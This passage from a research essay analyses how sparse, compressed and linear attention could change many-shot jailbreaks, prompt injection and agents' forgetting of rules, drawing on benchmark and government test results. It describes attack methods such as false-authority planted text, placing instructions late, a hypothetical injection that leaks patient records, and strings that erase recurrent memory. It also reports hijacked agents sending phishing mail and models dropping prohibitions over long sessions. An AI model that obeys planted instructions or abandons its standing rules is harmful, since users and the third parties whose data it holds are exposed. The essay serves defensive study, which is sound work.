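Under the delta rule, which writes only the difference between a new value and what the state already holds, the pattern forms quickly and then stops growing. If each write fully replaces the old value, a new harmful request reads back 50% of "comply" after one example, 75% after two and 99% after seven, because each example closes half the remaining gap. An attacker would therefore gain little from such a layer by going from ten examples to 256. Layers that replace only part of the old value would need more examples to reach the same level and would average over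 more of them.

Decay weakens the attack by reducing what earlier examples contribute. If the additive state keeps 99.9% of its content at each token, an example loses 18% of its contribution by the end of the next one, and all 256 together contribute no more than five or six undecayed examples would. At 99.99%, they contribute as much as about 50. But the layer could learn to retain a recurring pattern.

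All of this is inferred from the update rules. Few studies have directly measured how linear models learn from many examples, so the closest evidence is indirect. In MiniMax's experiment with sliding windows, M2's performance dropped little on general in-context learning tasks but a lot on translating into a language it had to learn from the prompt. One plausible reason is that translation depends on particular words and rules, whereas a model can pick up a classification pattern from whatever examples are in view. Sliding windows work differently from linear attention, but they also cut off access to distant text.

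The small models in *Safin-1* provide more direct evidence about linear attention. Three of its twelve LongBench tasks test learning from worked examples in the prompt. Adding saved checkpoints of the recurrent state improved a purely linear Gated DeltaNet model on all three, which suggests that its final state had lost some useful information from the examples. The model's average over all twelve tasks rose from 11.9 to 14.9, compared with 13.8 and 15.4 for two dense models. All the scores are low because the models are small.

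The third premise is only partly true of the large hybrid models people use. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 have dense layers that can read every example directly, so an attack through in-context learning can still work through those layers as usual. The linear layers might strengthen or weaken the attack.

### Jailbreak results for Qwen3.5 hybrids

*Safin-1* also tests two hybrid models on jailbreaks, the Qwen3.5 models from its checkpoint comparison (4 billion and 35 billion parameters). Each was tested with and without checkpoints on five sets of jailbreak prompts and on XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

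They then froze the model and trained only a "Safety State", a table of the same shape as the recurrent state. It is stored among the checkpoints, where the model can read from it at any token. All figures are percentages, and lower is better. FORTRESS was the hardest of the five sets.

| Model | Average attack success | FORTRESS | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 7.3 | 24.8 | 8.8 |
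| with checkpoints | 6.7 | 23.2 | 8.6 |
| with checkpoints and Safety State | 3.8 | 13.6 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 6.9 | 23.8 | 16.8 |
| with checkpoints | 5.9 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| with checkpoints and Safety State | 2.8 | 11.8 | 19.6 |

Checkpoints alone made little difference on average, and on two of the five sets the larger model did slightly worse with them. The Safety State roughly halved the success rate. A LoRA adapter (a conventional small add-on) trained on the same data did nearly as well on the larger model, with a 3.0% success rate, but made it refuse 27.6% of harmless requests. The Safety State also lowered the larger model's average on four capability tests from 82.1 to 78.6.

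These numbers don't measure how hybrids respond to many-shot jailbreaks. None of the five sets is a many-shot test, and the team gives no results by prompt length. Long text appears only in the Safety State's training, where some requests followed 512 or 2,048 tokens of harmless conversation. Even 2,048 tokens would hold only about ten examples of 200 tokens. Because the comparison is between hybrids with and without checkpoints, it also can't show whether a dense model would have been safer.

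The Safety State adds to the argument about linear attention by showing that the contents of a recurrent memory can shift refusal without any example to recall. It is a table of numbers and contains no conversation to look up, but reading from it changes how often the model refuses. Training produced this table and pushed it towards refusal, so the result doesn't establish whether reading several hundred harmful examples could change a recurrent memory enough to reduce refusal by as much.

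### An experiment that could answer the question

No published experiment seems to have tested whether changing the attention mechanism affects many-shot jailbreaking. For sparse attention, a tester could run DeepSeek-V3.2 with selection on and off, as Zhang and Chen did for retrieval, and do the same with MiniCPM4.1-8B, whose selector often picks the wrong text. For linear attention, the test needs two models trained side by side with the same safety training. Moonshot's Kimi Linear and its dense-attention counterpart come close to meeting this requirement.

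Each model would receive between 0 and 1,024 examples, in four versions of equal length:

| The prompt contains | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests with compliant answers, then a harmful request | The full attack |
| Harmless questions and answers, then a harmful request | Length plus the habit of answering |
| Unrelated prose, then a harmful request | Length alone |
| Labelled examples of a harmless task, then a new case | In-context learning in general |

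The tester would record the probability of a harmful answer as well as the success rate, and fit $C$ and $\alpha$ for each type of attention. If selection lowered $\alpha$ for both the attack and the harmless task, the model would be safer only because it learned less from any examples. If selection also changed the results with unrelated prose, it would be affecting refusal directly. For a linear model, the curve should flatten early because the delta rule saturates quickly. The tester could measure how fast the pattern fades by moving the examples further from the final request.

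For sparse models, the tester should also log which examples the indexer selects, and compare varied examples with near-identical ones. If jailbreaks still work under selection because their examples are redundant, then turning selection on should weaken those with near-identical examples the least.

The test would have to be larger than the existing ones. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 40% one takes about 390 requests per condition, by the standard calculation for independent samples with an 80% chance of detection. Testing both models on the same requests would reduce that number. With 50 independent requests per condition, the test would usually miss a ten-point difference.

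## Hidden instructions and forgotten instructions in long inputs

A many-shot jailbreak needs many examples, but a prompt injection can work with a single planted sentence. The agent that reads it may also have to follow a legitimate rule that is only one sentence long, such as one in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the start of the context). Obeying the planted sentence and forgetting the rule are separate failures, but both can lead to the same harmful action, and a change in the attention mechanism could cause either one.

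### Retrieving an instruction is not the same as obeying it

A model that summarises a web page should be able to read a planted instruction, and even warn the user about it, without carrying it out. For the attack to succeed, the model has to retrieve the instruction and then obey it:

$$P(\text{obeyed}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{obeyed} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

Suppose a dense model retrieves every planted instruction and obeys 5% of them. If sparse selection made it miss 40% of the instructions, the attack success rate would fall to 3%. Training the dense model to obey only one instruction in 200 would cut the rate to 0.5%. Missing text is also a poor defense, because a layer that skips a planted sentence may also skip facts the user needs.

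If a dense model already retrieves nearly every planted instruction, selection can't make retrieval much more likely. But it can make the model more likely to obey a retrieved instruction by dropping the rule or the user's request, either of which might have kept the model from obeying.

A model can likewise fail to access a genuine rule or fail to apply it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) examines long dialogues in which models remember a constraint but stop acting on it under ordinary social pressure, and treats this as a failure to apply information rather than to access it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a similar problem in coding agents. An agent instructed in its system prompt to run tests after every edit may stop doing so late in a long session, even though the instruction is still in its context.

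A tester who sees only that the model broke a rule can't tell whether the model missed the rule or ignored it. Asking the model to quote the rule helps, but the question may trigger a lookup that the original task did not.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists forgetting orders such as "never modify production" among the typical failures of long-running agents. One cause it gives is that early constraints scroll out of the context. No attention mechanism can fix this, because the rule is no longer in the input to be retrieved.

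### One long session under each kind of attention

An agent might handle a clinic's correspondence under a rule, placed near the start of its context, that forbids sending patient records outside the clinic. About 300,000 tokens later, the agent opens a supplier's web page that contains a hidden instruction to attach the patient list to its replies. After another 200,000 tokens, the user asks the agent to answer the supplier. By then, the rule is about 500,000 tokens back and the hidden instruction is about 200,000 tokens back.

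In a dense layer, the agent can read both. If $x_s$ is the attention score of token $s$, the ratio of the weights on the two passages is

$$\frac{w_{\text{rule}}}{w_{\text{planted}}} = \frac{\sum_{s \in \text{rule}} e^{x_s}}{\sum_{s \in \text{planted}} e^{x_s}} .$$

The sum over all the other tokens cancels out, so adding harmless emails reduces the weight on both passages but doesn't change the ratio between them. If each passage has 30 tokens and the rule's tokens score one point higher, the rule gets 2.7 times as much weight however long the input is. This assumes that the scores don't change, but in practice they also depend on position.

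A sparse layer can upset this balance. Suppose, for illustration, that an indexer selects each passage 90% of the time and that the two selections are independent.

| Selected | Chance | Effect in that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 81% | Same balance as in a dense layer, with less dilution |
| Only the rule | 9% | The planted line has no direct influence |
| Only the planted line | 9% | The rule can't oppose it |
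| Neither | 1% | Neither has any direct influence |

These figures cover one layer and one token, and other layers or later tokens may correct a bad selection. The selections also probably aren't independent. The user's request and the planted line are both about replying to a supplier, so an indexer may well rank the line above a rule that mentions neither suppliers nor replies. An indexer working as trained can therefore favor a planted line.

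The riskiest moment may come earlier, when the agent has just opened the page. The planted line is then among the most recent tokens, which DeepSeek-V4 and MiniMax-M3 always attend to, while the rule is 300,000 tokens back and has to be selected. In M3, the rule is more likely to be selected if it falls within the first 128 tokens. V4's heavy layers keep a trace of the rule wherever it is, but only in a mixture of 128 tokens. That mixture might preserve the subject of the rule but lose the word "never", and one word can be the only difference between a prohibition and a permission.

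In a linear layer, the relative strength of the two instructions depends on how far apart they are. If a head keeps 99.999% of its state at each token, then 5% of the rule remains when the agent reads the planted line. By the time of the user's request, 0.7% of the rule and 14% of the line remain. The line is still about 20 times as strong as the rule, because both have faded at the same rate since the agent read the line. A head that has learned to keep its decay factor at 1 for such content would avoid this.

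Under the delta rule, the planted line could also partly overwrite the genuine policy on patient records if it is worded as a new policy, because the two may have similar keys. Researchers have found that certain short strings can make state space models lose much of what their state contained, so an attacker might be able to erase an instruction without contradicting it.

The mechanisms therefore predict different effects of length and position:

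| Attention | More harmless text | Position of an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Weakens both instructions together | Matters as far as training has made it matter, often favouring the beginning and end |
| Sparse | Can remove either one abruptly, once other text outranks it | Matters little, apart from the first block and the most recent tokens |
| Compressed | Leaves a faint trace of both in heavily pooled entries | Wording is exact only within the recent window |
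| Linear | Weakens both, unless the layer learns to protect them | Strongly favours the later instruction |

A hybrid with many dense layers should behave more like a dense model, since those layers do most of the retrieval. All of this is inferred from the update and selection rules.

### Planted instructions in long documents

Most injection benchmarks can't test these predictions because their inputs are too short. DeepSeek-V3.2 selects 2,048 tokens, so it selects all of an input of a few hundred tokens and works like a dense model. *MINE* (2026) has a more suitable set of 694 paired tests. Each pair has the same question in a short text and in a version expanded to about 4,000 words. At that length, V3.2 would have to leave out more than half of the tokens.

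In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested instructions planted in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The models had to review a scientific paper, screen a résumé, review a code change or summarise an email thread, with 100 synthetic documents for each task. The planted text was meant to get the paper a high rating, put the candidate on the shortlist, get the code approved or add a link to the summary. The most effective handwritten attack was text falsely attributed to someone in authority, such as a senior engineer.

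In code review, the attack on Llama-3.1-8B, a dense model, succeeded in 53% of cases when the planted text was on the first line and 87% when it was on the last. Since a dense model can also favor late instructions, attributing this effect to linear attention would require showing that it is larger in a linear model than in a comparable dense one.

Liu and colleagues also compared defences on their long documents with results on three short benchmarks. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

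| Defence | Short benchmarks | Long documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28–67 | 98 |
| SecInfer (extra computation when answering) | 0–1 | 91 |
| MetaSecAlign 8B (a model trained to resist injection) | 0–1 | 78 |
| PromptLocate (finds and removes planted text) | 0 | 45 |

Length can't account for all of this difference. The undefended model also did worse on the long documents, so the tasks or the attacks must have been harder to resist. Liu and colleagues describe the comparison as using one attack throughout, but the long-document averages match their results for the false-authority attack, which was stronger than the others. They did find in a separate controlled test that adding harmless text had an effect of its own, but they don't know whether the cause was dilution or the changed position of the instructions.

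Their results also allow a rough comparison between dense attention and a linear hybrid. The false-authority attack succeeded 98% of the time on average on both Qwen3-8B, which is dense, and Qwen3.5-9B, a linear hybrid. The hybrid's linear layers didn't protect it. But with rates this close to 100%, the results could hardly show whether the hybrid is more vulnerable, and the two models also differ in their training.

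OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did better, at 61%. Part of its lead may come from the test format, because the GPT models received the genuine instruction in a separate system message, while the Qwen models received it in the same message as the document.

### When genuine rules stop working

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, measured how well 12 models followed standing rules over 4,416 simulated sessions. In each session, an agent had to investigate a fault in a web application. On its second turn, it read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a long report, and software checked it against the rules.

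Results for individual rules are available for four models. The table shows the percentage of reports that followed each rule, and nearly every figure is based on 30 sessions.

| Model | Attention | No bullet points, turn 5 | No bullet points, turn 25 | Incident number, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | Dense | 73 | 20 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Linear hybrid | 60 | 10 | 100 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | Mamba hybrid | 77 | 63 | 100 |
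| Gemma 4 31B | Dense and sliding-window | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The kind of attention doesn't explain the pattern. A dense model and a linear hybrid both stopped following the rule, while Gemma, in which many layers attend only to recent text, followed it almost perfectly. Gamage doesn't know why Gemma did so well. Another dense model, Llama 3.3 70B, broke at least one rule in 3% of sessions at turn 5 and 47% at turn 25.

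Mistral and Qwen3.5 also can't have lost the whole policy file, because they kept including the incident number it required. Qwen3.5's results don't fully fit Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. The model followed the other four prohibitions in at least 90% of reports at every point, but it added a required closing tag in less than half of them. The pattern Gamage describes would be bad for safety because rules against leaking passwords or running untrusted code are prohibitions.

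Gamage attributes the decline to dilution of attention, but one of the experiments casts doubt on this. Pure dilution should depend on the number of tokens rather than their subject. Adding 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all, generally made models break more rules. Two of the models were also given neutral descriptions of similar length, which did much less harm. By Gamage's estimate, the content of the cloud-computing descriptions accounted for 62% of the effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and all of it in Llama 3.3 70B.

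The models may instead have imitated their own earlier replies. Each report with an incident number, or reply with bullet points, gives the model an example to follow. Gamage considers this explanation and can't rule it out. If it is right, efficient attention may do little to stop the decline, because models read their latest replies better than the rest of the context under every attention design.

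These sessions reached at most about 35,000 tokens, so they don't show whether a model would still follow a rule after 500,000. The rules also covered arbitrary matters of style, which safety training doesn't reinforce. They came from a file rather than the system prompt, and a model trained to distrust instructions in files might reasonably give them less weight.

There is less evidence on sparse models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular. GLM-5.3 uses sparse attention, so its indexer could have skipped the instructions, but the model could also have been poorly trained to follow them. There is no dense version of GLM-5.3 to compare it with.

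Repeating a rule is a simple remedy, and given how sparse and linear attention work, it should help efficient models at least as much as dense ones. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes an agent that receives a short reminder just before each decision where it tends to go wrong. The reminder is then in the recent text, where a sparse layer will probably read it and a linear layer will not yet have lost it. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions at least every seven turns for Qwen3.5 and every ten for Mistral. Those intervals seem too long for a safety rule, because by then the models already break the rule half the time.

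Developers of sparse models could also exempt the rules from selection. In Ho and colleagues' method, a model declares what it will read, but the system text, the question and the instructions always stay visible. A linear layer can't do this because it doesn't store the rules as a separate entry. Neither reminders nor exemptions make a model obey what it reads. If a model learns to trust reminders that appear mid-session, an attacker can try to imitate them.

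### Hijacking tests of Chinese models

The best-known government results come from DeepSeek models that predate the company's sparse attention. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It measured agent hijacking, in which a prompt injection diverts an agent from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading US models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

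All three DeepSeek models use dense attention, so selection can't have caused that gap. A retrieval advantage probably doesn't explain it either, because the US models would have had to miss at least eleven of the twelve planted instructions while still doing their tasks well.

Evidence from a public competition supports the same conclusion. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to hijack 13 models without the user noticing. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate for Kimi K2, a dense model, was 4.8%, and DeepSeek V3.1 was hijacked at least once in every scenario it faced. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score similarly on a test of scientific knowledge despite their different hijack rates, and Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness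 depends more on a model's family and training recipe than on its capability.

They also reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all 13 models and two others. Of the attacks Kimi K2 could process, 35% succeeded, compared with 30% for the version trained to reason before answering. Both have the same dense attention design, so attention doesn't explain the difference. But the competition is weak evidence about buried instructions, because the planted text was always in the last part of the transcript.

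The most relevant test of a sparse model is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Each model acted as an agent working with simulated emails, calendars and documents, which contained attempts to make it carry out one of four malicious tasks. For each model, task and route of attack, CAISI picked the most effective of 31 public attacks and measured it on new cases. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. When software tailored the attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models.

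CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2 is probably more robust than other open-weight models. Its security tests included DeepSeek V4, which uses sparse, compressed attention, and Kimi K2.6, from the K2 family, which uses dense attention. GLM-5.2, which is sparse, therefore seems to have resisted hijacking better than the dense Kimi K2.6 and better than DeepSeek V4, which also selects text with an indexer. The comparison with US models is less fair to GLM-5.2 because the US models ran with their developers' additional safeguards and the open-weight models did not.

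These results suggest that, at ordinary input lengths, post-training affects a model's vulnerability to hijacking much more than architecture does. Dense models were among both the most and the least vulnerable open-weight models across the tests, and a sparse model did best in the one government test that included several designs. None of the tests measured instructions buried hundreds of thousands of tokens deep, where the type of attention could still have an effect.

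Other government evaluations of efficient models have looked at different issues. CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits, which concerns misuse by users rather than prompt injection.

Running the same weights with and without selection would isolate the effect of sparse attention here, as it did for retrieval. A tester could place a rule and a planted instruction at various depths and record which the indexer selected before each action. Tencent (2026) has built a test for DeepSeek's agent software that records the path from the planted text to the action. Adding the indexer's selections to such a record would distinguish instructions the indexer did not select from those it selected but the model did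 not follow.

### Detecting injections from attention patterns

Some defences try to detect planted instructions by examining the model's attention. Attention Tracker, for example, measures how much attention certain heads give to the user's instruction. If that attention drops sharply while the model is reading a document, the model may be following an instruction planted in the document instead.

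*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Rennervate, which tries to identify which input tokens were planted. It lets the model begin a response and records the attention from each response token to each input token in every head. A small trained network combines these numbers into one suspicion score per input token. Rennervate then averages the scores over neighbouring tokens and raises an alarm if it finds a long enough run of suspicious ones. It can also delete that run so that the model can carry on with the user's task.

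Zhong and colleagues report that Rennervate outperformed 15 other defences on five models and six datasets, and that it remained effective against attackers who knew about it. It needs access to the model's internal attention weights, so a customer who uses a closed model over the internet can't run it.

Efficient attention changes what such a detector has to work with:

| Attention | What a detector can read | What is missing |
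|---|---|---|
| Dense | A weight for every input token in every head | Nothing |
| Sparse | Weights for the selected tokens, and index scores | Attention weights for all other tokens |
| Compressed | Weights for pooled entries | The share of each token within an entry |
| Linear | The state and its changes | Any stored weights for past tokens |

In a sparse layer, the missing attention weights may matter little, since a token that the layer doesn't select has no direct influence on the response there. Indirect influence is harder to trace, because the tokens just after a planted sentence could attend to it while it was recent, and their keys and values may carry some of its content. If the layer later selects those tokens instead, the detector would flag the wrong text. The index scores, a signal that dense models don't have, might compensate, since DeepSeek-V3.2 computes one for every earlier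 token, selected or not.

Pooling makes an injection harder to locate. If a detector flags one of V4's heavily pooled entries, the planted instruction could be anywhere among 128 tokens, and deleting all of them might remove genuine content. The detector might also miss a 20-token instruction entirely, because pooling weakens its signal. V4's light layers, whose entries each draw on eight tokens, would locate the instruction more precisely if they selected the passage.

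A linear layer has no list of weights, but software can reconstruct something similar. For Kimi Delta Attention, the output can be rewritten as a sum over past tokens:

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} v_s \,\big(\beta_s\, k_s^{\top} A_{s+1} A_{s+2} \cdots A_t\, q_t\big), \qquad A_j = D_j\left(I - \beta_j k_j k_j^{\top}\right).$$

The number in brackets acts as the weight of token $s$. The matrices $A_j$ account for what later tokens erased or caused to fade. These weights can be negative and don't add up to 1, so a detector trained on ordinary attention couldn't use them unchanged. To compute them, the software would have to keep every token's key and decay factors, which uses up much of the memory that linear attention saves. It could compute the weights for a few suspicious actions, such as sending an email, rather than for every token.

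In hybrids, a detector can read the dense layers, but it might still miss an injection that acts through the recurrent states. Even this partial check is impossible in MiniMax M4 and the other models without dense layers.

Attention-based detection of prompt injections is already unreliable on long documents in dense models. Liu and colleagues tested Attention Tracker on LongPIBench with Llama-3.1-8B. Depending on the task, it missed 0% to 21% of the injections and flagged 23% to 43% of the clean documents. On résumés, it caught every injection but flagged 35% of the clean résumés. If 10 résumés out of 1,000 contained injections, an employer would get about 357 alarms, and 347 of them would be false.

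Most of the other detectors in that test did worse, either flagging nearly everything or missing nearly everything. PIShield, which uses a model's internal features, raised no false alarms but missed between 13% and 85% of the injections. Results from a dense Llama don't show whether any of these methods works on sparse or linear models. Running Rennervate on DeepSeek-V3.2 with selection on and off would be a good first test.
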